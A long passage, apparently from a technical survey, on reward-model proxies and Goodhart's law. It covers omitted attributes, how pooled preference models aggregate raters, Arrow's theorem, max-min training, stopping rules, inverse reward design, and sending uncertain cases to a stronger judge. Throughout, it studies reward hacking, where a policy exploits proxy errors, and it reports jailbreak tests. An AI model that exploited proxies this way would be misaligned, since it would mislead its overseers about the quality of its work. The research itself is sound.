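2. Lowering it slightly frees some resources and leaves the proxy score unchanged.
3. Spending those resources on a measured attribute raises the proxy score.
4. The supposed final state therefore did not maximise the proxy.

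This need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes may matter little, but the second theorem gives a condition under which it is. For every level of utility u, the set of states worth at least u that resources allow must be compact, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not extend without limit in any direction. Then, for any u and any incomplete proxy, full optimisation leaves people with utility of u or less, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can reach its maximum without pushing utility permanently below some level. With mild further assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition.

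An example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes the mechanism visible. Utility is happiness plus beauty, and resources limit them to

2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy measures only happiness and neither attribute can go below zero, optimisation ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty could fall to −10, optimisation would push it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would be −5.7.

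Neth argues that the theorem does not establish that optimisation makes things worse than they were at the start, because the lowest possible values may not be very low. For example, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25 if we start from 2 of each, but lowers it from 6 if we start from 3 of each. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail in those cases too. Neth proposes a simpler condition, that the starting state is better than every possible state in which a particular omitted attribute is at its minimum. Together with the first theorem, this implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than they were at the start. The condition is plausible wherever the omitted attribute is important and currently at a reasonable level.

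How much does it help to add proxies? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender has four attributes, which are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising the sum of J of them gives a total utility of 10√J:

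| Attributes measured | Final utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 20 |

Each new proxy protects the attribute it measures, and the total rises. But a community that started with 4.5 of each attribute, a total of 18, would still be worse off after optimisation with three proxies. The losses in this example are mild only because no attribute can fall below zero. Under the conditions of the second theorem, omitting a single attribute is enough to cause any level of harm if that attribute can fall far enough.

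Five reward models for engagement may measure engagement more accurately than one, but optimising for engagement will still reduce community well-being. Adding a proxy that only correlates with well-being offers limited protection, because Goodhart's law applies to it too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider changing the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by devoting slightly more of the limited resources to it. In Neth's example, when happiness is at 4 and beauty is at 1, the same resources produce eight times as much beauty as happiness, so the designer should start rewarding beauty. If the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes while the other attributes stay fixed, the process converges on the best possible state, given some assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

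Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on utility, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding policy is to optimise the best available proxy and stop when utility starts to fall. The designer then needs to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell when damage takes time to appear, which could be ten years for the financial advice discussed in an earlier section.

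## Telling measurement error from a real conflict of values

When the people behind two proxies want different things, both proxies can be accurate, and "correcting" the gap between them means overruling somebody.

In an invented example, a patient whose cancer has spread asks a chatbot how long they have to live. The chatbot replies that most people with this diagnosis die within a year, and that the patient should put their affairs in order soon. Doctors and former patients then score the answer from 0 to 10. The doctors' scores average 8 and the former patients' scores average 4.

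The gap between the two groups' ratings may be noise from a few raters who were careless or in a bad mood. One group may also lack a fact that the other has. For instance, the doctors may know that the patient must soon choose between more chemotherapy and hospice care, and needs a plain figure to choose well. Or both groups may understand the situation equally well but weigh candour against comfort differently.

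### Evidence that separates the explanations

| Test | Noise | Missing fact | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more ratings | Gap shrinks towards zero | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Give the fact to both groups | No systematic change | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Rate other blunt answers | No consistent direction | Same direction where the fact matters | Same direction |

The easiest test is to collect more ratings. If scores within each of two groups have a standard deviation of 2, then with one rater per group, chance alone gives the gap between the groups' average scores a standard deviation of 2.8, so a gap of 4 could easily be due to chance. With 50 raters per group, this standard deviation falls to 0.4, and chance no longer plausibly explains a gap of 4.

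Asking the same people again also helps, especially when they compare answers instead of scoring them. Suppose that half of all raters choose a blunt answer over a gentler one. They may all be indifferent, or they may be split into two camps with firm, opposite views. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory applied to reward learning, reports that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild conditions. If everyone is indifferent, a rater's two choices will match half the time. If each camp favors its answer by 2 points in the Bradley–Terry model, they will match 79% of the time.

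To test for a missing fact, the developer can explain the choice between chemotherapy and hospice care to a random half of each group. If the gap falls from 4 points to 1 among the informed raters, the missing fact accounted for most of it. If the gap stays at 4, some other fact may still be missing. For example, the patients may believe that bad news shortens lives. That belief would produce a stable difference between the groups, but the dispute would still be factual. The patients may also give low scores to everything, so the developer should compare the groups' scores on answers that are not blunt. The developer should infer a conflict of values only after ruling out such explanations, and even then cannot be certain of it.

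### What a pooled reward model does with the gap

Developers usually train one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It can be a passing mood, a fact that only some raters know, or the rater's identity, so the term covers all three explanations. They proved that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons implicitly ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

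The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score:

1. At the best fit, a small change in an answer's score no longer improves the predictions. This requires the answer's average predicted win rate to equal its average actual win rate.
2. Count each answer as winning half the time against itself. The predicted average for an answer with score t is then the average of 1/(1 + exp(r(z) − t)) over all answers z.
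3. This is the same function of t for every answer, and it always increases with t.
4. The answer with the higher actual win rate must therefore have the higher score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality in the first step back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

If hidden context is only noise, the result is reassuring. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, then under a mild further condition the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Pooling is more troublesome when the raters disagree. Suppose that 60% of them are doctors and 40% are patients, and that they rank three answers as follows:

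| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (doctors) | Blunt | Gentle | Vague |
| 30% (most patients) | Gentle | Vague | Blunt |
| 10% (other patients) | Vague | Gentle | Blunt |

The blunt answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so its Borda count is 60%. The gentle answer loses to the blunt one but beats the vague one by 90% to 10%, which gives it a count of 65%. The vague answer gets 25%. The reward model therefore puts the gentle answer first, although a majority would reject it in favour of the blunt one. (The percentages come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who use abstract options.)

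Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures gives the gentle answer a lead of about 0.15 over the blunt one. The model then predicts that 54% of raters prefer the gentle answer, but only 40% do. Optimisation can turn this small lead into a near-certainty that the policy will give the gentle answer. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the best policy multiplies the gentle answer's odds against the blunt one by about two million.

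The choice of the gentle answer is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank the blunt one last. But if the vague answer, which hardly anyone wants, is removed, the blunt one wins. With three nearly identical vague answers, the gentle answer's count rises to 77.5%. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies often depends on how the developer sampled them. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer must decide which answers count as similar.

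Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a tenth of all raters, all of them doctors, pretended to prefer the vague answer to the gentle one, the blunt answer would win.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues equate this with another voting rule, the Copeland rule. The blunt answer would then win, and the training data would not show that 40% ranked it last.

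Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons removes information that matters a great deal to a minority and only slightly inconveniences everyone else. The medical comparisons are just as ambiguous. If the doctors would score the blunt and gentle answers 8 and 7, and the patients would score them 4 and 7, the gentle answer has the higher average, 7 against 6.4. If the doctors would score them 10 and 3, and the patients 0 and 3, the blunt answer has the higher average, 6 against 3. Both cases produce identical comparisons, so collecting more of them can't show which answer has the higher average.

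### Making the conflict visible

An ordinary ensemble would not reveal this conflict, because with enough data all its members would learn the same compromise scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a single model to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the model returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

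where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents the effect of hidden context, so it need not disappear as the data grow. A blunt answer that divides the raters should get a wide distribution.

They tested this on a dataset in which half the labels reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel part of the data so that a model could not guess from the prompt which standard applied. When the first version was trained only on helpfulness labels, the answer itself explained 89% of the variance in scores. That share was 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that the combined labels mixed two standards.

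They then used 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of label preferred the harmful response in 25% of pairs. The version with ten scores did so in 32% of pairs when judged by its mean, but in only 13% when judged by the first percentile of its distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. They did not train a chatbot against the scores, so they do not show whether the benefit would persist under such training.

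A wide distribution also doesn't show whether the cause is careless raters, a missing fact or a clash of values, so the developer would still need the tests above. Judging answers by a low percentile makes sense when the low scores are warnings of harm. But for the blunt medical answer, it would let the patients' objections override the doctors' reasons even though no one had decided that they should.

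### Arrow's theorem

Could a better voting rule avoid these problems? Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, limits what any rule can do with rankings. Suppose that there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. No rule for turning the voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets all of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
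- *Collective rationality*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.
- *No dictator*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

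When the inputs are rankings, no rule can satisfy all five conditions. The Borda count violates independence, which is why the vague answer could affect which of the other two ranked higher. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A reward model cannot represent a cycle, because it gives each answer a single number.

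It is less clear how often cycles occur. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. This cannot be true for every set of answers, because if voters rank three options at random, the probability levels off at about 9% as the number of voters grows. The medical example has no cycle because every rater has a favourite point on the scale from blunt to vague, and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. When preferences have this shape, majority voting always gives a consistent result for an odd number of voters.

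A developer can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result by adding up the raters' scores, if a point means the same for every rater. The sum always gives a transitive ranking, respects unanimity and has no dictator. It violates Arrow's independence condition, which rules out using the size of anyone's preference, but it satisfies a weaker form because the order of A and B depends only on the scores that A and B received. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns, even with numerical scores, if each person's scores have their own zero point and unit.

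Reward models do not make scores comparable between groups. In the Bradley–Terry model, a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger differences between scores, whether or not they care more about the outcome. The doctors, if they agree about something that matters little to them, could therefore get larger differences than the patients, who may care intensely but disagree among themselves.

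Reward models can do worse than the theorem requires. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that reward models that are linear in fixed features can violate even unanimity, scoring B above A when every rater prefers A. Because the model has to fit all the comparisons with the same few parameters, it may get a unanimous one wrong to fit the rest. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that reduces both these violations and conflicts with majority preferences.

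Another line of work doesn't use a single score. *Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy whose answers do at least as well as any other policy's in pairwise comparisons, averaged over raters. For one prompt with a fixed set of answers and no KL penalty, this is a voting method called a maximal lottery. In a symmetrical cycle of three answers, it would choose each with probability one third, but in the medical example it would always choose the blunt answer.

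Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has the best possible worst case when the developer has only one anonymous comparison per rater. They measure the worst case by the ratio of average welfare under the best policy to average welfare under the policy the method produces. This ratio grows roughly as η/2 for Nash learning, where η measures how reliably raters choose what they prefer. For a reward model optimised without a KL penalty, it grows at least as fast as η. The guarantee covers only average welfare, so it doesn't specifically protect the 40% who ranked the blunt answer last.

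*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes representing groups in proportion to their size. If 60% of patients wanted a blunt answer and 40% wanted a gentle one, a chatbot that couldn't tell which a patient wanted would give the blunt answer 60% of the time and the gentle one 40% of the time. 52% of patients would then get the answer they preferred, whereas always giving the blunt answer would satisfy 60%. Proportionality makes more sense for a chatbot that suggests poems than for one that tells people how long they have to live.

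### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep the groups separate. They sort raters into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each group, and look for the policy that maximises

minimum over groups of (average reward for that group) − β × KL(new policy, reference policy)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy using that group's reward model alone.

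A single reward model served minorities poorly in tests that used GPT-4 to simulate raters with two sets of preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times larger, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on such a model beat the original policy in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 45% judged by the minority's. Max-min training raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%.

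The majority lost nothing, which is encouraging, but the groups in at least one of the experiments were not really in conflict. In a smaller test with film reviews, the majority cared only that reviews were positive and the minority cared only that they were short, so a short, positive review satisfied everyone. But when some people want a prognosis stated plainly and others do not want to hear it, no wording is likely to satisfy both.

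Where interests do conflict, max-min training gives great weight to the group with the lowest scores, whatever its size. Suppose 99 raters score one answer 9 and another 4, while a single rater with unusual tastes scores them 3 and 3.5. If that rater counts as a group, max-min training chooses the second answer, so 99 people lose 5 points each and one gains half a point. Max-min training also rewards a group for exaggerating its complaints.

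Which group counts as worst off may be an accident of scaling, since a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the doctors score the blunt answer 8 and the gentle answer 7, and the patients score them 4 and 7, max-min training chooses the gentle answer because its lowest score is higher. Adding 5 to both of the patients' scores would make the blunt answer win, even though the patients would still prefer the gentle one by the same margin.

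The group whose reward determines training may also be the one the developer knows least about. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film-review experiment and found that max-min training served the minority poorly when the minority supplied little of the data. The minority needed a share of about 20% to come near parity. The bound on a reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the bound for a group with 5% of the data is about 4.4 times as large as for a group with 95%, other things being equal. Max-min training then optimises mostly for the least reliable reward model. The paper's method reduces this problem by learning features common to all groups from the whole dataset and only a few weights from each group's own data. This improved win rates by up to 20%, but it helps only to the extent that the groups have something in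 common.

### Is there a true target?

All of these methods leave open what it would mean for a score to be wrong when well-informed raters still disagree. One view is that there is a true target from which every proxy departs. The analysis of omitted attributes in the previous section assumes such a target, but Neth points out that it requires weaker assumptions than it seems to. One of Neth's conditions for the failure of proxies assumes only that states of the world can be ordered, perhaps incompletely, from worse to better. Another assumes only that there is a best state. Neither requires value to be a unique quantity.

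On this view, the dispute between doctors and patients has a right answer, at least if the target ranks the two medical answers, and both groups' scores are evidence about it. This explains why it makes sense to look for missing facts, and how all the raters could be wrong together. The view is weakest when both groups know everything relevant and still disagree. Its defenders then have to explain what makes one group mistaken, and no external anchor obviously settles that. Even the patient's own verdict a month later may not settle it, because the answer they received may have shaped that verdict. Neth's model also assumes a solution to the problem of comparing different people's well-being, which is much of what the doctors and patients disagree about.

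Charlie Steiner's *Goodhart: Endgame* rejects the search for true values. Steiner argues that people are physical systems, and that inferring what a person wants requires a model that divides their behaviour into preferences, beliefs and mistakes. Several models can fit equally well, even given complete knowledge of the person's brain. For example, a patient may say they want the truth and then leave their test results unopened. In one model, the patient values knowing the truth and leaves the results unopened out of weakness, while in another, the patient values not knowing and said otherwise out of politeness. Steiner holds that both models can be acceptable, and that nobody has to combine them as if only one were correct.

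On this view, what people call departure from the true target is a divergence between different ways of inferring values. In ordinary cases this changes little. If every rater likes an answer that recommends a fatal dose, they have made a mistake by any reasonable account of what they want. The view matters more in unfamiliar situations where the inferred values conflict. Someone who believes in a true target may suspect that one model is right to rate an outcome as wonderful and that the others underrate it. Steiner thinks the idea of human preferences is breaking down in such situations, and that an AI system should be cautious about entering them at all.

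Steiner's alternative is to choose between models according to how people want to be modelled. Steiner accepts that this is circular, because those wishes also have to be inferred. Relying on them is also the view's weakest point in the medical case, since the doctors may want the system to follow a patient's considered statements while the patients want it to follow their reactions. The unsolved problems Steiner lists include how to elicit these higher-order preferences and how to use them to change the learning procedure. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every available option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Caution about unfamiliar situations then doesn't help in choosing between the options.

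## What a system can do when its proxies disagree

A system often has to act before it can find out why its proxies disagree. It can keep optimising but give disputed outputs a lower score, stop optimising, fall back on a known safe option, or ask a person or a stronger judge. Each response needs information that the proxies do not supply, and most responses give little protection when every proxy has the same error.

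| Response | What it requires | If every proxy overrates an output |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the score | Disagreement that grows with the error | The score barely falls |
| Stop optimising | A limit on how far the proxy is from the target | Training stops too late if the limit comes from the proxies |
| Fall back | A safe option, and a way to recognise unfamiliar situations | The system carries on, unless it treats novelty itself as dangerous |
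| Ask | A better-informed judge with time to answer | The system does not ask |

### Reducing the score

A developer who chooses the first response applies a pessimistic rule, such as taking the minimum of the proxies' scores, and otherwise trains as usual. This is easy to automate but works only if the proxies disagree more where their errors are larger. Hahami and colleagues point out one reason ordinary reward models may not meet this condition. Suppose that 51% of annotators would prefer A to B in one comparison and 99% would in another. If a single annotator judges each pair and chooses A both times, the training data record the same result for both, so the reward model gets no information about which preference was closer.

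They recommend using probabilities as labels, which a language-model judge can supply by reporting its confidence. They also recommend training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The labels probably matter more than the formula, because the usual Bradley–Terry objective also favours accurate probabilities when given such labels. Better calibration does not correct errors that all the reward models share, so an overlong summary that they all overrate keeps its full score.

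### Stopping before quality falls

A developer can instead stop training, but the ensemble's own reward is a poor guide to when. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four evaluators from different makers, including the model itself, as the reward. The model's accuracy rose and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving.

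*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule with a guarantee. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the policy's expected reward is found by multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two reward functions measures how differently they rank policies.

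Suppose the developer knows that the target is within an angle θ of the proxy. Then:

1. A training step moves the policy in a direction at some angle φ to the proxy.
2. The proxy score rises by the distance moved × the length of the proxy's reward vector × cos φ.
3. The angle between the step and the target is at most φ + θ.
4. The target cannot fall while φ + θ is 90 degrees or less, which means while cos φ is at least sin θ.

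The developer should therefore stop as soon as

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

With θ = 30 degrees, this happens when a step gains less than half of what it would gain by moving straight in the proxy's direction. Early steps can go nearly straight. Later the policy reaches limits, since no frequency can fall below zero, and it has to move along them at a growing angle to the proxy. If the optimiser always takes the steepest route, the gain per unit of distance only declines, and the rule picks the point on the route with the best worst case. (The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, which must be a slip.)

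Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, where they knew both reward functions and could calculate the angle. The target rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule halts training as soon as any target within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most would still be rising.

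The guarantee also depends on θ being large enough. If the target is further from the proxy than θ, the rule can do as badly as unrestricted optimisation. Comparing several proxies cannot establish an upper limit on this angle, but it can show that a proposed limit is too low. The angle between two proxies is never more than the sum of their angles to the target, so if two proxies are 40 degrees apart, at least one is 20 degrees or more from the target. A developer who had assumed a limit of 15 degrees for both would have to raise it. Close agreement does not show that the proxies are near the target, because ten proxies within 5 degrees of one another could all be 60 degrees from it. If θ were set to 5 degrees in that case, training would continue until the gain per unit of distance fell to 9% of its maximum, when it should have stopped at 87%.

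An assumption about the errors can turn the spread into an estimate. Suppose each proxy is the target plus an independent error, and all the errors are equally large. In a space with many dimensions, such errors are almost at right angles to one another and to the target, which gives

cos(angle to target) = √cos(angle between proxies)

Two proxies 40 degrees apart would then each be about 29 degrees from the target. Shared error moves the proxies closer together but further from the target, so it makes this estimate too low, which is more dangerous than too high. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle to the target directly from an expensive but reliable source, such as expert judgement.

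Stopping a training run at the right time still leaves the faulty proxy in place for the next one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same point and recommends combining limits on optimisation with changes to the reward.

### Starting from a conservative policy

Some developers hope to prevent exploitation by keeping a policy close to its reference policy in an earlier stage of training, before optimising it against the reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can make exploitation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on a fixed set of preferences, using three strengths of penalty for departing from the reference policy. They then optimised each version against the mean score of three smaller reward models and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

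Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by dividing the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the score ratio, and adding up the positive differences over the run. The damage was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. Average disagreement between the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09. They suggest that conservative training narrows the range of a policy's answers, which leaves few ways to raise the score in later training except by exploiting errors.

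This is weak evidence, because three results will fall in increasing order by chance one time in six and the paper reports no repeated runs. The variety of the policies' answers, measured by entropy, was almost the same at all three settings. The paper's appendix derives the opposite of the claimed relation, with a stronger penalty giving higher entropy. The penalty in the second stage also grew with the one in the first, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

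The damage measure also has a problem. In the least conservative run, the difference between proxy and accuracy reached about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was measured as zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant. Since the measure ignores negative differences, that run's low damage score may be an artefact. The result justifies checking conservative policies during later optimisation, but not yet avoiding them.

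### Inverse reward design

Before a system can fall back on a safe option, it has to recognise that it has left the conditions its reward was suited to. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function does not mention lava. When the robot meets lava, the reward taken literally gives it no reason to go round.

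Their method treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × intended reward earned in training)

Here the reward earned in training is what a robot following the stated reward would earn on average, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate is the intended reward. The training environment contains no lava, so a candidate's weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Alice's reward is therefore equally good evidence for a candidate that penalises lava and one that rewards it.

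The robot samples a set of candidate reward functions and chooses the route with the highest worst-case value across them. Suppose that reaching the target earns 20 points, each step loses 1, and three equally likely candidates give each lava square −10, 0 or 10 points. A direct route of 5 steps crosses two lava squares, so it is worth −5, 15 or 35. A detour of 9 steps avoids the lava and is worth 11 under every candidate. A robot that planned for the average would take the direct route, which averages 15 because the possible penalty and bonus cancel. This robot takes the detour because the direct route could be worth as little as −5.

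The same method handles proxies that agree in training but disagree later. In one test, two sensors both identified every type of terrain correctly in training, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour. On the new map, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. If both had classified lava as the target, every candidate reward function that fitted the training behaviour would have rewarded entering lava, and the robot would have driven into it.

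Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidates, and this choice determines the robot's default behaviour. If every candidate gives the starting position a value of zero, the robot stays put when the candidates disagree widely. If zero is the average value of its behaviour in training, the robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The second choice worked better in a preliminary comparison, probably because most of the new maps still had a familiar kind of route. Neither choice is safe everywhere; a car, for instance, should not stop on a motorway because it is uncertain.

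In a harder version, the robot received 50 measurements of each square and had no label for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was a simple function of the measurements, but did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer the intended reward from behaviour planned using the classifier's output, which is not a simple function of the measurements. The method assumes that something close to the intended reward is among the candidates and that designers don't make systematic mistakes, such as always forgetting the same kind of harm.

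### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine falling back with asking. Their agent can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy that people already trust. It keeps a list of world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step it does the following:

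1. It takes the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a level β, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models. Call that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value X that the mentor would achieve in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive amount, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

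Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of β.

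A further theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For such an event E,

P(the agent ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The constant c compares this model with an altered copy, which makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. Before E happens, no observation can favour one over the other, so their probabilities stay in the ratio c. If β is high enough, the copy remains among the models that the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. The proof requires that the list include these copies, which it does if recognising E takes little enough computation.

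This protects against some errors that no ensemble of trained reward models would reveal. The agent avoids a new kind of event even if every reward so far has been favourable, because one of its models predicts disaster. It is not protected against kinds of harm that have already occurred. If the mentor already gives slightly misleading answers and earns high rewards for them, the agent has no reason to avoid giving them too.

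The theorem is also hard to use. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.01, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.99995. A designer cannot calculate c for a disaster that nobody has described, so although the theorem guarantees that some β is sufficient, the designer cannot tell which. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of models, and that they have not bounded how long it takes to match the mentor. The total number of questions can also grow without limit even as the probability of deferring falls. If that probability were 1/√t at step t, the agent would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and 20,000 in its first hundred million.

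### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a fast reward model with 8 billion parameters to compare pairs of answers. When its uncertainty about a pair exceeded a set level, they sent the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. They avoided ensembles because ordinary reward models' scores contain arbitrary constants that can look like disagreement. Their uncertainty measure comes from one model and grows with a pair's distance from the training data. It is meant to pick out unfamiliar pairs rather than close calls, where people would be divided and a stronger judge adds little.

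On RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with known preferences, they compared this method with sending the same number of pairs at random:

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time, uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 seconds |
| 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 156 seconds |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 seconds |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 seconds |
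| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 seconds |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 seconds |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs achieved 38% of the possible improvement, and sending it 42.5% achieved 86%. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, which suggests that the uncertain pairs were harder.

The benefit in training was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained a language model with the combined system and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests. Its win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge handled 18.3% of the comparisons. Sending the judge a similar share, chosen at random, gave 28.5%. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

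If a system consults the judge only when the fast model is uncertain, the judge can't correct the fast model's confident mistakes. RM-Bench, another test, includes hard pairs in which style differences are likely to mislead a reward model. The fast model alone was right on 44.9% of these, worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44% of all the benchmark's pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, but the judge alone scored 78.9%, so many of the remaining errors were confident mistakes by the fast model. An ensemble whose members all prefer the same style would have the same weakness. A judge can also share the proxies' errors, and then consulting it won't correct them.

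### What caution costs

A system that is cautious about novelty rules out good outputs as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" just as it avoids lava. Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to any unprecedented event, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably not be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor took the decisive step.

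Asking can recover some of these losses, if the answer is worth more than the question costs. Suppose that accepting a good output gains g, accepting a bad one loses L, falling back gains nothing, and asking a reliable judge costs c. If the output is bad with probability p, the average results are:

- accept: (1 − p)g − pL
- fall back: 0
- ask: (1 − p)g − c

Asking is better than accepting when pL is greater than c, and better than falling back when (1 − p)g is greater than c. With g = 1, L = 10 and c = 0.2, the system should accept the output if p is below 2%, ask if p is between 2% and 80%, and fall back if p is above 80%.

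Disagreement is useful here only as evidence about p, and the system will make mistakes if it assumes that p is zero whenever the proxies agree. In Kohli's test, 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. At that rate and with these stakes, accepting an agreed output without asking would lose 0.91 on average, compared with 0.2 for asking.

There can be too many questions for the judge to answer, even if each is worth asking. If a service produces a million answers a day and sends 10% of them to people who spend a minute on each, it needs about 208 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers in a hurry make more mistakes, which undermines the assumption that the judge is reliable. During training, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers per prompt, from 6 pairs for 4 answers to 120 for 16. Disagreement may also grow as the policy changes, as it did in Coste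 and colleagues' experiments, in which case a fixed threshold would send more cases to the judge over time.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of questions but lets more errors through. Xu and colleagues suggest adding the judge's verdicts to the reward model's training data so that similar cases no longer need a question. They have not tested this, and the reward model would also learn the judge's mistakes and become confident about them.
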